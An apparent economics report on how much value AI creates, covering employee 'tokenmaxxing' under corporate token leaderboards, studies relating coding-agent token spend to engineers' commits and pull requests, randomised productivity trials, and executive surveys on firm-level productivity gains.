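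The rise in surplus from $116 billion to $183 billion equals a little over 0.2% of the American economy's annual output. Adding this to economic growth would be wrong, because ordinary output figures also leave out the surplus from everything else. Sex, Drugs and Economics objects to broader measures that add the benefits of a few chosen free goods, because people may be getting less from other things over the same period. For example, someone who now asks a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine has gained only the chatbot's extra benefit over the search engine.

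### Costs to other people

Each respondent considers giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might refuse $200 to give it up mainly because classmates who kept it would write better essays than hers. If the whole class lost AI, each student would lose less, so adding up their separate answers overstates what AI is worth to the class. The same problem arose with the two rival translation agencies that each bought AI to keep its clients.

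Other costs fall on people who may not use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that prices have risen for things data centres need, such as memory chips. Anyone buying a computer pays more as a result. Much of that increase is a transfer to chip makers rather than a loss to the economy, but neither AI revenue nor the Stanford surveys include what these buyers lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also name addiction and the loss of expertise as possible harms, and faster scientific discovery as a possible benefit, but do not put a value on any of them.

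## What happens when employers reward token use

In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies ranked employees by the number of tokens they used or required them to spend a minimum amount. Some employees responded by using tokens they didn't need. This became known as tokenmaxxing, a term that covers both enthusiasts who run as many agents as they can and worried employees who inflate their usage. In both cases, the employer paid for the tokens and an AI company recorded the revenue.

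### From leaderboards to spending caps

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026, according to *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia's chips process many of those tokens, and Huang did not explain the figure. An engineer who spent that much would have to produce at least $250,000 more a year to cover the bill. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive.

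In April, the news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built Claudeonomics, a leaderboard of token use. It drew on data for more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user had used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. The leaderboard closed two days later. Meta said the employee took it down without being asked (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*).

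The cost of those tokens is unclear. Gergely estimates that they would cost $900 million at Anthropic's published prices and guesses that Meta paid more than $100 million after discounts. They would cost about $300 million at the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses. If nearly all of them were cached text, they would cost about $12 million at Opus 5.5's current price of $0.20 per million cached tokens.

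A Salesforce engineer told Gergely that the company expected staff to spend at least $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A program on their computers updated the total every 15 minutes, and anyone could look up a colleague's spending.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. In May, the Financial Times reported that some employees were running agents on pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon shut down the leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The company said KiroRank had never been a formal or approved tool.

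*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and introduced its $1,500 monthly cap per employee soon after a top executive publicly questioned the gains. The overspending may reflect a poor forecast more than waste. By mid-June, Meta and AT&T were also limiting employees' use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft later set limits too, and Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* cites a report that Meta has dropped token counts from engineers' evaluations.

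### Goodhart's law

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

When nobody monitors token use, engineers mostly use tokens because they have work for an agent to do, so token use loosely tracks useful work. Once a manager rewards token use, engineers can raise theirs by finding more work for the agent or by wasting tokens. Wasting tokens is easier, and engineers with the least useful work to show have the most to gain from it.

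Suppose a team of four engineers finishes 100 jobs a month. The table shows what they might spend on tokens with no target, with a $300 minimum, and with a public ranking that the two lightest users decide to climb.

| | Jobs finished | No target | $300 minimum | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | $100 | $300 | $700 |
| Ben | 18 | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Chloe | 33 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
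| Dev | 37 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Total | 100 | $1,000 | $1,300 | $1,900 |

With no target, the engineers who spend more also finish more jobs. The minimum makes Ana, Ben and Chloe look alike, and the ranking puts Ana first, although Chloe finishes nearly three times as many jobs as Ana. The AI supplier's revenue from the team rises by 30% under the minimum and 90% under the ranking, while the team finishes the same 100 jobs. The firm's value added falls by $300 under the minimum and $900 under the ranking.

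Padding token use can also reduce output. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they had asked AI questions the documentation already answered, prototyped features only to throw them away, and given agents jobs that were much faster to do by hand. The engineer only wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI and didn't care about the leaderboard. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees still suspected that managers were watching it, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026).

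In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the behaviour with AI models playing the employees. They told some models to keep a coding agent working and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a standard set of software repairs, the first group used 21,100 tokens per task and succeeded 48.8% of the time, while the second used 9,400 and succeeded 48.2%. The simulation shows what maximising tokens costs, but not how many people would do it for a place on a leaderboard, because the models were following instructions.

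### How much spending was inflated

Nobody has measured how much employees inflate their token use when employers reward it. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a study of engineers at the software company JetBrains, and concluded that reports of such inflation "remain anecdotal". Most employers couldn't check, because their records show how many tokens a person used but not what for. Meta may be an exception, because engineers there told Gergely that prompts can be viewed.

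Companies have confirmed that the Meta and Amazon leaderboards existed and closed, but the accounts of waste come mainly from a few unnamed employees. Engineers at Meta described "massive waste" and said that careless AI-written code had caused some outages. The engineer at Salesforce said colleagues asked AI for whole products that they would never ship. The largest sum in these stories is the $500 million that an unnamed company spent on Claude in a month, reportedly because it failed to set limits rather than because employees padded their use.

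The best-known cases also seem to have been unusual. In *TokenBudgeting*, the SemiAnalysis report on conversations with more than 50 companies, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) blame these cases on poor incentives and lax oversight that they did not find elsewhere. At many of the companies, most employees spent far less than their caps allowed. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI spending to investors, and it found many of these companies at an AI conference. Managers may also not know when their own staff pad their token use. But the report's finding fits the payment records, in which the typical firm spends very little on AI.

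Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta supplies 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which would have been roughly $350 million to $580 million in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that was padding, it raised Anthropic's revenue by about 2% in a quarter when revenue grew by 144%. Meta's leaderboard therefore explains almost none of that growth.

Padding across all of Anthropic's customers is harder to bound. Revenue grew another 47% in the third quarter, after the leaderboards had closed and many of the caps were in place. If padding had been 20% of second-quarter revenue and then stopped completely, other spending would have had to grow by about 83% for revenue to grow that much. That would be slower than the previous quarter's growth, so the totals alone can't rule out that much padding.

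### The case for rewarding use

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Amazon's approach didn't sound healthy, but he made the best case for doing something like it. He said that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive. An engineer who tried a coding agent in 2025 and gave up may not find out that it has improved unless someone pushes them to try again. Employers also learn from heavy use which jobs agents can do.

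Cohen and Mohen (2026) argue in *Our AI agent experience* that a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Both run AI-related businesses. They are right about the token bill, which a firm can cut within weeks. But code that engineers wrote to raise their token use is harder to undo, because someone has to maintain or remove it.

Amazon still uses token counts. In an October memo to engineers, it called such measures "deeply flawed" but said they had correlated well with the results that matter, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. This is plausible, since token counts could still track results if most people don't inflate their use. But Amazon published no figures, and the correlation may exist because its best teams took up AI first. Amazon asks managers to learn why the lightest users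 aren't getting much from AI and whether the heaviest users are delivering more.

Shopify was already doing something similar. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the top spenders what they were using the tokens for. Employees have much less reason to pad their token use when someone senior may ask to see the result. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it now cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the increase was intentional. Thawar told Gergely that the cutoff had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems. These checks are better at catching waste than poor work. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code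 that colleagues have to sort out.

### Budgets and cheaper models

Token budgets vary widely among the companies that Huang and colleagues spoke to. Workday and Stripe allow about $2,000 a month per employee. A cybersecurity company allows $800 for junior staff and up to $4,000 for senior staff, and exceeding the limit only prompts a conversation with a manager. A large US airline sets each project's token budget as part of its expenses, based on the revenue it expects from the project. This ties spending to a result, but it also gives managers who want more tokens a reason to forecast more revenue.

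A cap mostly affects the heaviest users, and a token count can't show whether they are the most wasteful or the most productive. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. When an aerospace manufacturer introduced a $250 monthly limit, some of its keenest users reached it in four days. At some firms, employees now draft their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which does not count against the budget, before using metered tokens on Claude. This saves money, but the budget no longer reflects all of their AI use.

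Other firms have made a cheaper model the default. A consultant at Bain complained in ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) that many people use Opus for everything, including emails, which a cheaper model could handle. But a cheaper model can cost more on harder work. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, while a weak one costs 40 cents and succeeds six times in ten. Each failure uses $12.50 of an employee's time. Switching to the weak model cuts the token bill per finished job from $1.11 to 67 cents, but raises the full cost, including employee time, from $2.50 to $9.

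Sending the model less text can also raise costs. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool output that an agent received raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing.

### Cost per finished task

Cohen wants managers to compare the cost of a finished piece of work with and without AI. At one of his and Mohen's companies, three people with no experience built a website in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. At $50 an hour, their time would add about $3,600, so the total would still be less than a tenth of the agency's quote. The difference is a saving only if the company would otherwise have paid the agency.

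*The Harness Effect* (2026) turns the idea into two ratios, quality per dollar and completed tasks per million tokens. Both depend on who judges the quality and which tasks are chosen. Suppose an engineer fixes ten easy bugs for $1 each, then a hard one for $40, and the hard fix is worth $500 to the firm. It raises the average cost from $1 to $4.55 per bug, so an engineer whose manager watches that average has an incentive to skip the hard bug.

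Something similar happened in a simulation by Xu and colleagues, where telling the simulated employees to economise cut the success rate on hard repairs from 39.8% to 25.0%. Excluding cached text, the average saving was only about 23 cents per task, even if every token cost as much as Opus 5.5's output. Most firms would pay far more than that per task to fix 15 more of every hundred hard bugs.

People judged on finished work also have a reason to call it finished too early. Xu and colleagues suggest fining employees who approve faulty work, with the fine set at the damage divided by the chance of getting caught. If a fault costs the firm $1,000 and its checks catch one fault in five, the fine would be $5,000, which few employers could collect.

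Software firms often use merged code changes as their measure of finished work. Dividing the token bill by that number counts research and planning as waste and credits AI with code that people wrote by hand. The ratio can also change while the work stays the same. JetBrains used about 45% more tokens for the same number of code changes in weeks spent on a newly released model. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording which task each agent session served, so that a firm can compare the cost of similar tasks and see what became of the work.

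## Whether engineers who spend more tokens produce more

Few firms record what each agent session was for, so researchers have compared engineers' token bills with the code they write. They usually count commits (saved changes to a program's code) or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review). Both are recorded with a date and the engineer's name, and few other office jobs produce such records.

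### Comparing engineers and comparing weeks

In the made-up team from the previous section, when there was no target, Dev spent four times as much on tokens as Ana and finished three times as many jobs. Dev may be more experienced, or may work on newer code that agents handle well. If either explains the gap in output, it is a selection effect, and Ana would not catch up by quadrupling her spending.

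Comparing Ana's heavy weeks with her light weeks removes this problem, because her skill and her job stay much the same. But she may use more tokens in a week because a deadline is near, and she would have written more code that week even without AI.

Agarwal and colleagues made both comparisons at JetBrains. The company sends every call to a coding agent through an internal gateway that counts the tokens. The researchers matched five weeks of these counts, from 29 June to 2 August 2026, to the commits of 404 engineers. JetBrains had set no spending target, so the engineers had little reason to use more tokens than they needed.

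Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual (95% confidence interval 2% to 25%). Engineers who used twice as many tokens as others made about 8% more commits.

When weeks are compared by commits instead, those with twice as many as usual had only about 20% higher token use. Both results can be true because token use and commits are only loosely related. Most weeks that are high in one are fairly ordinary in the other.

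Commits are a rough measure of work, since an engineer may save ten small changes one week and a single large one the next. This noise would make the 20% figure too low, and when the researchers used lines of code to correct for it, the figure rose to about 40%. The noise should not bias the 10% figure, in which commits are the outcome, though it makes that estimate less precise. Token use was most closely related to commits on the same day, and the relationship disappeared after about four working days, so delays don't explain the weak link either.

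The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, weekly token spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. If a week at the 10th percentile cost $2 in tokens, a week at the 90th percentile with a similar number of commits would cost $78 to $480.

Four measures of output (commits, lines changed, fixes for known bugs, and days with a commit) together explained 38% of the differences in spend between engineers, but only 13% of the week-to-week changes in an engineer's own spend. Totaling tokens and commits by team did not noticeably strengthen the link. The engineer's identity alone explained 79% of the variation in spend, although the researchers calculated that figure from the same data they used to fit the model, which inflates it. Token spend at JetBrains was largely a working habit, so ranking these engineers by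 spend would mostly show who likes to work through agents.

### Tokens that no commit accounts for

Some of the tokens used at JetBrains led to no code. Agarwal and colleagues could only put bounds on how many, because the records don't link agent sessions to commits.

The lower limit includes only tokens from weeks in which an engineer made no commits but spent more than the median. There were 49 such weeks, and they accounted for 3% of all tokens. The limit leaves out any tokens that led nowhere in a week with even one commit.

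The upper limit comes from curves fitted to how each engineer's spend rose with commits, which were used to predict spend in a week with none. If an engineer's average week costs $100 and the curve predicts $40 at zero commits, 40% of the spend does not vary with output. The two curves that fitted best gave 39% and 42%. Another gave 89%, but it predicted far more spend in weeks without commits than engineers had.

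The upper limit of about two fifths includes a lot of useful work. An engineer might spend $30 having an agent search an unfamiliar program for the cause of a fault, then decide that the fix belongs in another team's code. The search was useful even though it didn't lead to a commit. The same is true of tokens used on design or on reviewing a colleague's code.

A separate, anonymous survey of 412 JetBrains employees suggests that such work is common. In 89% of their reports on a coding agent, technical staff said they had used it that week for something besides writing code, most often data analysis, brainstorming or research. Only 63% of the reports mentioned coding.

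The survey also found signs of waste. About half of the technical staff who described how they had lost time mentioned wrong or poor output from the agent. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. Token counts don't show which of those experiments will prove useful.

Among the heaviest third of users, 36% of spending did not vary with commits, compared with 52% among the lightest third. A spending cap would therefore mainly affect the people whose token use is most closely tied to their commits.

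### A company that tried to double its output

JetBrains engineers chose how much to use AI, and five weeks is a short time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on tokens.

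It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold over that shorter period, so Claude Code spending per pull request grew roughly twelvefold.

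Some of the extra output may not have come from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated a gain of 46% by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers in early 2026, perhaps because of better models and automated reviewers, or perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. Two stricter methods put the average gain after a developer started using AI at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, but their results show that its size is uncertain.

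Developers could have met the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They apparently didn't, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain also began when each developer started using AI, and output hardly changed when the company announced the goal.

### Busy weeks at Microsoft

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared different weeks for the same engineer on a much larger scale, covering 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It measured use of the coding assistant Copilot by counting interactions, such as prompts and accepted suggestions, rather than tokens or dollars.

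To account for busy weeks, they compared weeks in which an engineer spent similar amounts of time in programming software and web browsers. They also checked whether an engineer's Copilot use predicted teammates' output, as it would if a shared deadline were driving both, and found that it barely did.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Extra pull requests, compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
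| 1 to 41 | 21% |
| 42 to 164 | 39% |
| 165 or more | 41% |

Most of the gain comes with light and moderate use. Going from moderate to heavy use adds almost nothing, although engineers did produce more large pull requests (seven or more files) in heavy weeks. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that engineers turn to Copilot in weeks when the work is easy. Because they hold working time fixed, their figures also leave out any hours Copilot saved.

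### What vendors report

Companies that sell software for tracking engineers' work have data from many more firms, but they have a commercial interest in the results and disclose only part of their methods.

One of them, Jellyfish, studied 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) reports that the 20% of developers who spent least on tokens spent $3 each over the quarter and merged 11 pull requests, while the 20% who spent most spent $1,822 each and merged 23. The token cost per pull request was 28 cents for the lowest spenders and $89.32 for the highest. According to Agarwal and colleagues, another vendor, Weave, reports that merged output per dollar of tokens fell by about 70% during 2026.

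Tokens are a small part of what a pull request costs, so the token bill per pull request can rise 300-fold while the full cost falls. Suppose a developer costs $50,000 a quarter in pay and overheads. With tokens added, each pull request costs about $4,550 in the lowest-spending fifth of developers and $2,250 in the highest. If tokens caused the whole difference, the firm would more than double a developer's output by spending less than 4% more. They almost certainly didn't cause all of it, because Jellyfish compares different people, as Ana's manager did.

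The ratio of tokens to commits also makes engineers look more efficient in busy weeks, whether or not they used the agent any better. At JetBrains, a week with twice the usual commits used 1.2 times the usual tokens, so its tokens per commit were 40% lower. Other scores don't include output. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) rates organisations on how well they reuse cached text and how rarely they choose expensive models, so an organisation could get a top score while producing nothing.

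### Ten times the spend

These studies can be put on one scale by asking how much extra output goes with ten times the spend. If output is m times as high when spend is s times as high, and each doubling of spend goes with the same percentage rise in output, then

output at ten times the spend = 10^(ln m ÷ ln s) × the original output

At the company with the doubling goal, m is 1.7 and s is about 20.4, which gives an exponent of 0.18. Since 10 to the power of 0.18 is about 1.5, ten times the spending goes with about 50% more pull requests.

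| Source | Comparison | Extra output for ten times the spend |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Same engineer, different weeks | 35% (7% to 109%) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Different engineers | 30% |
| He and colleagues | One company, July 2025 to April 2026 | about 50% |
| Heilman and colleagues | Same engineer, light and heavy weeks (interactions, not spend) | at most 28% |
| Jellyfish (vendor) | Lowest and highest fifths of developers by spend | 30% |

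Agarwal and colleagues get at most 76% for the company with the doubling goal because they compare the full 2.09-fold rise with the 20-fold rise in spending. Comparing the two over the same months gives 50%, but this could be too low because the spending figures leave out Cursor, which the company dropped in February 2026. If Cursor had also cost $42 per developer in July 2025, total spending would have grown only tenfold and the estimate would be about 69%.

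Vendors' data have also produced a higher figure. WorkOS, a software company, interviewed Jellyfish's head of research and reported that the top tenth of engineers are about twice as productive as the median and use ten times the tokens, which would be 100% on this scale. However, in Jellyfish's own article on the same comparison, the tenfold difference was in tokens per pull request. Twice as many pull requests at ten times the tokens each would use about twenty times the tokens in total, which would lower the figure to about 70%.

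The studies measure output differently and cover different companies, but they all find that output rises far less than spending. The two JetBrains rows are similar, which means the weak link between spending and output isn't just a result of comparing different people.

### When a small gain is worth the money

Spending ten times as much on tokens to get a third more output can still be worthwhile, depending on how much the firm already spends. Suppose an engineer's work is worth $4,000 a week to the firm and the extra tokens caused the extra commits at JetBrains. Doubling the tokens would then add a little under 10% to output, or about $380 a week. That gain exceeds the added cost if the engineer uses $100 of tokens a week, but not if the engineer already uses $1,000, because doubling would then cost another $1,000.

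A 1% rise in tokens goes with a 0.13% rise in commits, so a small increase pays for itself as long as the token bill is below 13% of the value of the engineer's output. In this example the limit is $520 a week, with a range of roughly $120 to $1,280 because the JetBrains estimate is uncertain. By the same rule, the $250,000 of tokens a year that Nvidia's chief executive wants a $500,000 engineer to use would make sense only if the engineer's work were worth about $1.9 million a year.

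The first tokens an engineer spends are therefore worth far more than the average token. This fits the Microsoft data, where even 1 to 41 interactions in a week were associated with 21% more pull requests.

Evidence from the company with the doubling goal seems to conflict with it. The heaviest quarter of users there roughly tripled their output after starting to use AI, while light users gained nothing. But He et al. sorted developers by how much they used AI after they started, and a developer whose output was growing for other reasons would also have used more AI. Part of the difference may come from the tools. Copilot's suggestions help a little each time someone accepts one, whereas an engineer may have to reorganise their work before an agent makes much difference.

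Some heavy users seem to produce a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the effort behind the daily work of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of working days with an estimated 12 hours or more of effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI had no comparison with engineers working without AI, so it doesn't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

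### Trials that take AI away

A randomised trial avoids the problem of engineers choosing their own AI use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, run in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

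The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Willison suggested that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect, and that METR's trial partly measured developers who were still learning. Evidence from the company with the doubling goal is mixed. Gains there rose with the amount of code a developer had written with AI, but not much with the number of months since they started using it. The age of the code may matter more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's newer projects and 12% in its older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Most developers in METR's trial were working in mature projects that they knew well.

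METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) says the true gains were probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

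Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI saves 22 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI saves the most time, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR's latest follow-up, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suit AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

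That is a large gain from a change of model, at least on a task with such a clear measure of success. But both groups had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster either was than people working without it. A firm setting a token budget would most like to know how the limit affects output, but no trial has yet randomly varied how many tokens engineers may use.

### How fast engineers feel

Firms that can't run a trial often ask their engineers how much time AI saves. At JetBrains, the median answer among technical staff who used coding agents was 10 hours a week. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI.

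The 2025 trial is a good reason to doubt such survey answers, though people don't always err in the same direction. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early Copilot experiment in which participants estimated an average gain of 35%, while the measured gain was 55.8%. Dividing survey answers by a standard factor would therefore not correct them.

Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate how much time AI frees for other work. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a chart of test results in one hour instead of nine, and reports eight hours saved. Without AI, nobody would have built the chart because it wasn't worth nine hours of work, so the firm has gained a chart but not eight extra hours. In 58% of the JetBrains reports on coding agents, staff said the agent had let them do tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so much of the time they reported saving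 may not have been freed for other work.

METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These are still opinions, and METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more. It could check the published work of two and was confident that both had overstated the value.

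### From more code to finished software

Most studies of token spend measure nothing after commits and pull requests, but somebody still has to check the code, combine it with other work and release it.

At the company with the doubling goal, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but that measure misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

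Faros AI, another vendor, reports worse results from 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output, according to a summary in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the best evidence on finished software. It uses Jellyfish's records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it late or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms completed and put into use showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also estimated how long each completed task would take an engineer and found no change in the average, so a shift to larger tasks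 doesn't appear to be hiding a gain.

They attribute much of the shortfall to review, which took longer and sent back a larger share of the code for revision. Suppose a team can write 100 changes a month and review 105. If agents help it write 123, it can release only 105 until it reviews faster. An engineer's 23% gain becomes a 5% gain for the team, while the team pays for the tokens used on all 123 changes.

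## Whether firms that spend more on AI become more productive

A firm can produce more software or other work without becoming more productive, because the extra sales may only cover its AI spending. Economists estimate AI's effect on whole firms by comparing those that buy it with those that don't, or heavy spenders with light ones. These comparisons can easily mislead, because well-run and fast-growing firms buy more AI.

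### How useless software can appear to work

Suppose there are 200 translation agencies. Half are well run and grow 10% a year, and the other half grow 2%. AI has no effect on any agency's growth. If 60 of the well-run agencies and 20 of the others buy it, the 80 buyers grow by 8% a year on average and the 120 non-buyers by 4.7%. An analyst comparing the two groups would credit AI with 3.3 percentage points of growth a year, but the whole difference is a selection effect, because the well-run agencies were more likely to buy AI.

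Real buyers of AI differ from non-buyers in much the same way. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's payment records to headcount data from the workforce data company Revelio Labs for 21,559 American firms. In the year before they started paying for AI, the median adopter increased its headcount by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of the adopters and 9.5% of the others.

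Comparing each firm with its own past removes permanent differences between firms. Economists usually then subtract the change at firms that didn't buy AI, a method called difference-in-differences. In the example above, this method still produces the false 3.3 points, because the buyers would have grown faster anyway. It works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, so researchers check whether they did so before the buyers adopted it. Matching firms by size, industry and past growth helps, but few databases record how well a firm is run.

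Researchers can also compare firms that have bought AI with firms that will buy it later. If next year's buyers contain the same mix of well-run and other agencies, they also grow by 8% until they buy, and the false effect disappears. Kharazian and colleagues made both comparisons. Firms that spent lightly on AI grew their headcount by 6.5% more than firms that never adopted it. They grew by 0.6% less than later adopters, a difference indistinguishable from zero, so the whole apparent gain came from the choice of comparison.

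Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that adopt it later can still mislead. An agency that wins a large client in March may buy AI and hire translators in April, both because of the client. Ruling this out requires a natural experiment, an outside event that changes how much AI a firm uses but is otherwise unrelated to its prospects. Such events are rare, and it is usually hard to be sure that they are otherwise unrelated.

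### What executives report

Surveys can avoid comparing firms by asking executives what AI has done for their own. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. (Yotzov and colleagues first summarised these results as "over 80%" reporting no impact, so both figures describe the same survey.)

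Firms, including those that don't use AI, reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. If only AI users reported an effect, about one in six of them did, and the average gain among all users was about 0.4%. "AI" here also covers robotics, image processing and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

The average also depends on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose between broad ranges, and the researchers counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred had really gained 50%, the average would be about 0.7%, more than double the published figure. Small gains are also hard to notice, so "no effect" can include effects too small to see. An executive whose sales move by 10% from year to year is unlikely to notice a 1% improvement from AI.

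The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer staff. American executives expected the largest gain, about 2.3%. British executives raised their forecast from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% by the turn of the year. These panels have predicted their own sales and employment fairly accurately in the past, but the effects of a new technology are harder to forecast. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year.

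Executives also mostly tell investors about productivity gains they expect from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 transcripts of American companies' earnings calls and found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains. Executives have good reason to mention gains they have already made, so the scarcity of such claims suggests that most had few to report.

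### When the gain does not show in revenue

Finance chiefs give a somewhat higher figure. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives of American firms around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The last two answers imply a second estimate of the productivity gain:

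implied gain in productivity = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 2% and cut its staff by 1%, for example, the implied gain is about 3%.

| Average across firms | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per worker, as executives perceived it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects delay. A firm's staff may already work faster while the firm is still experimenting and training, and the revenue comes later. They point out that the perceived gain for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, which is consistent with revenue lagging by a year.

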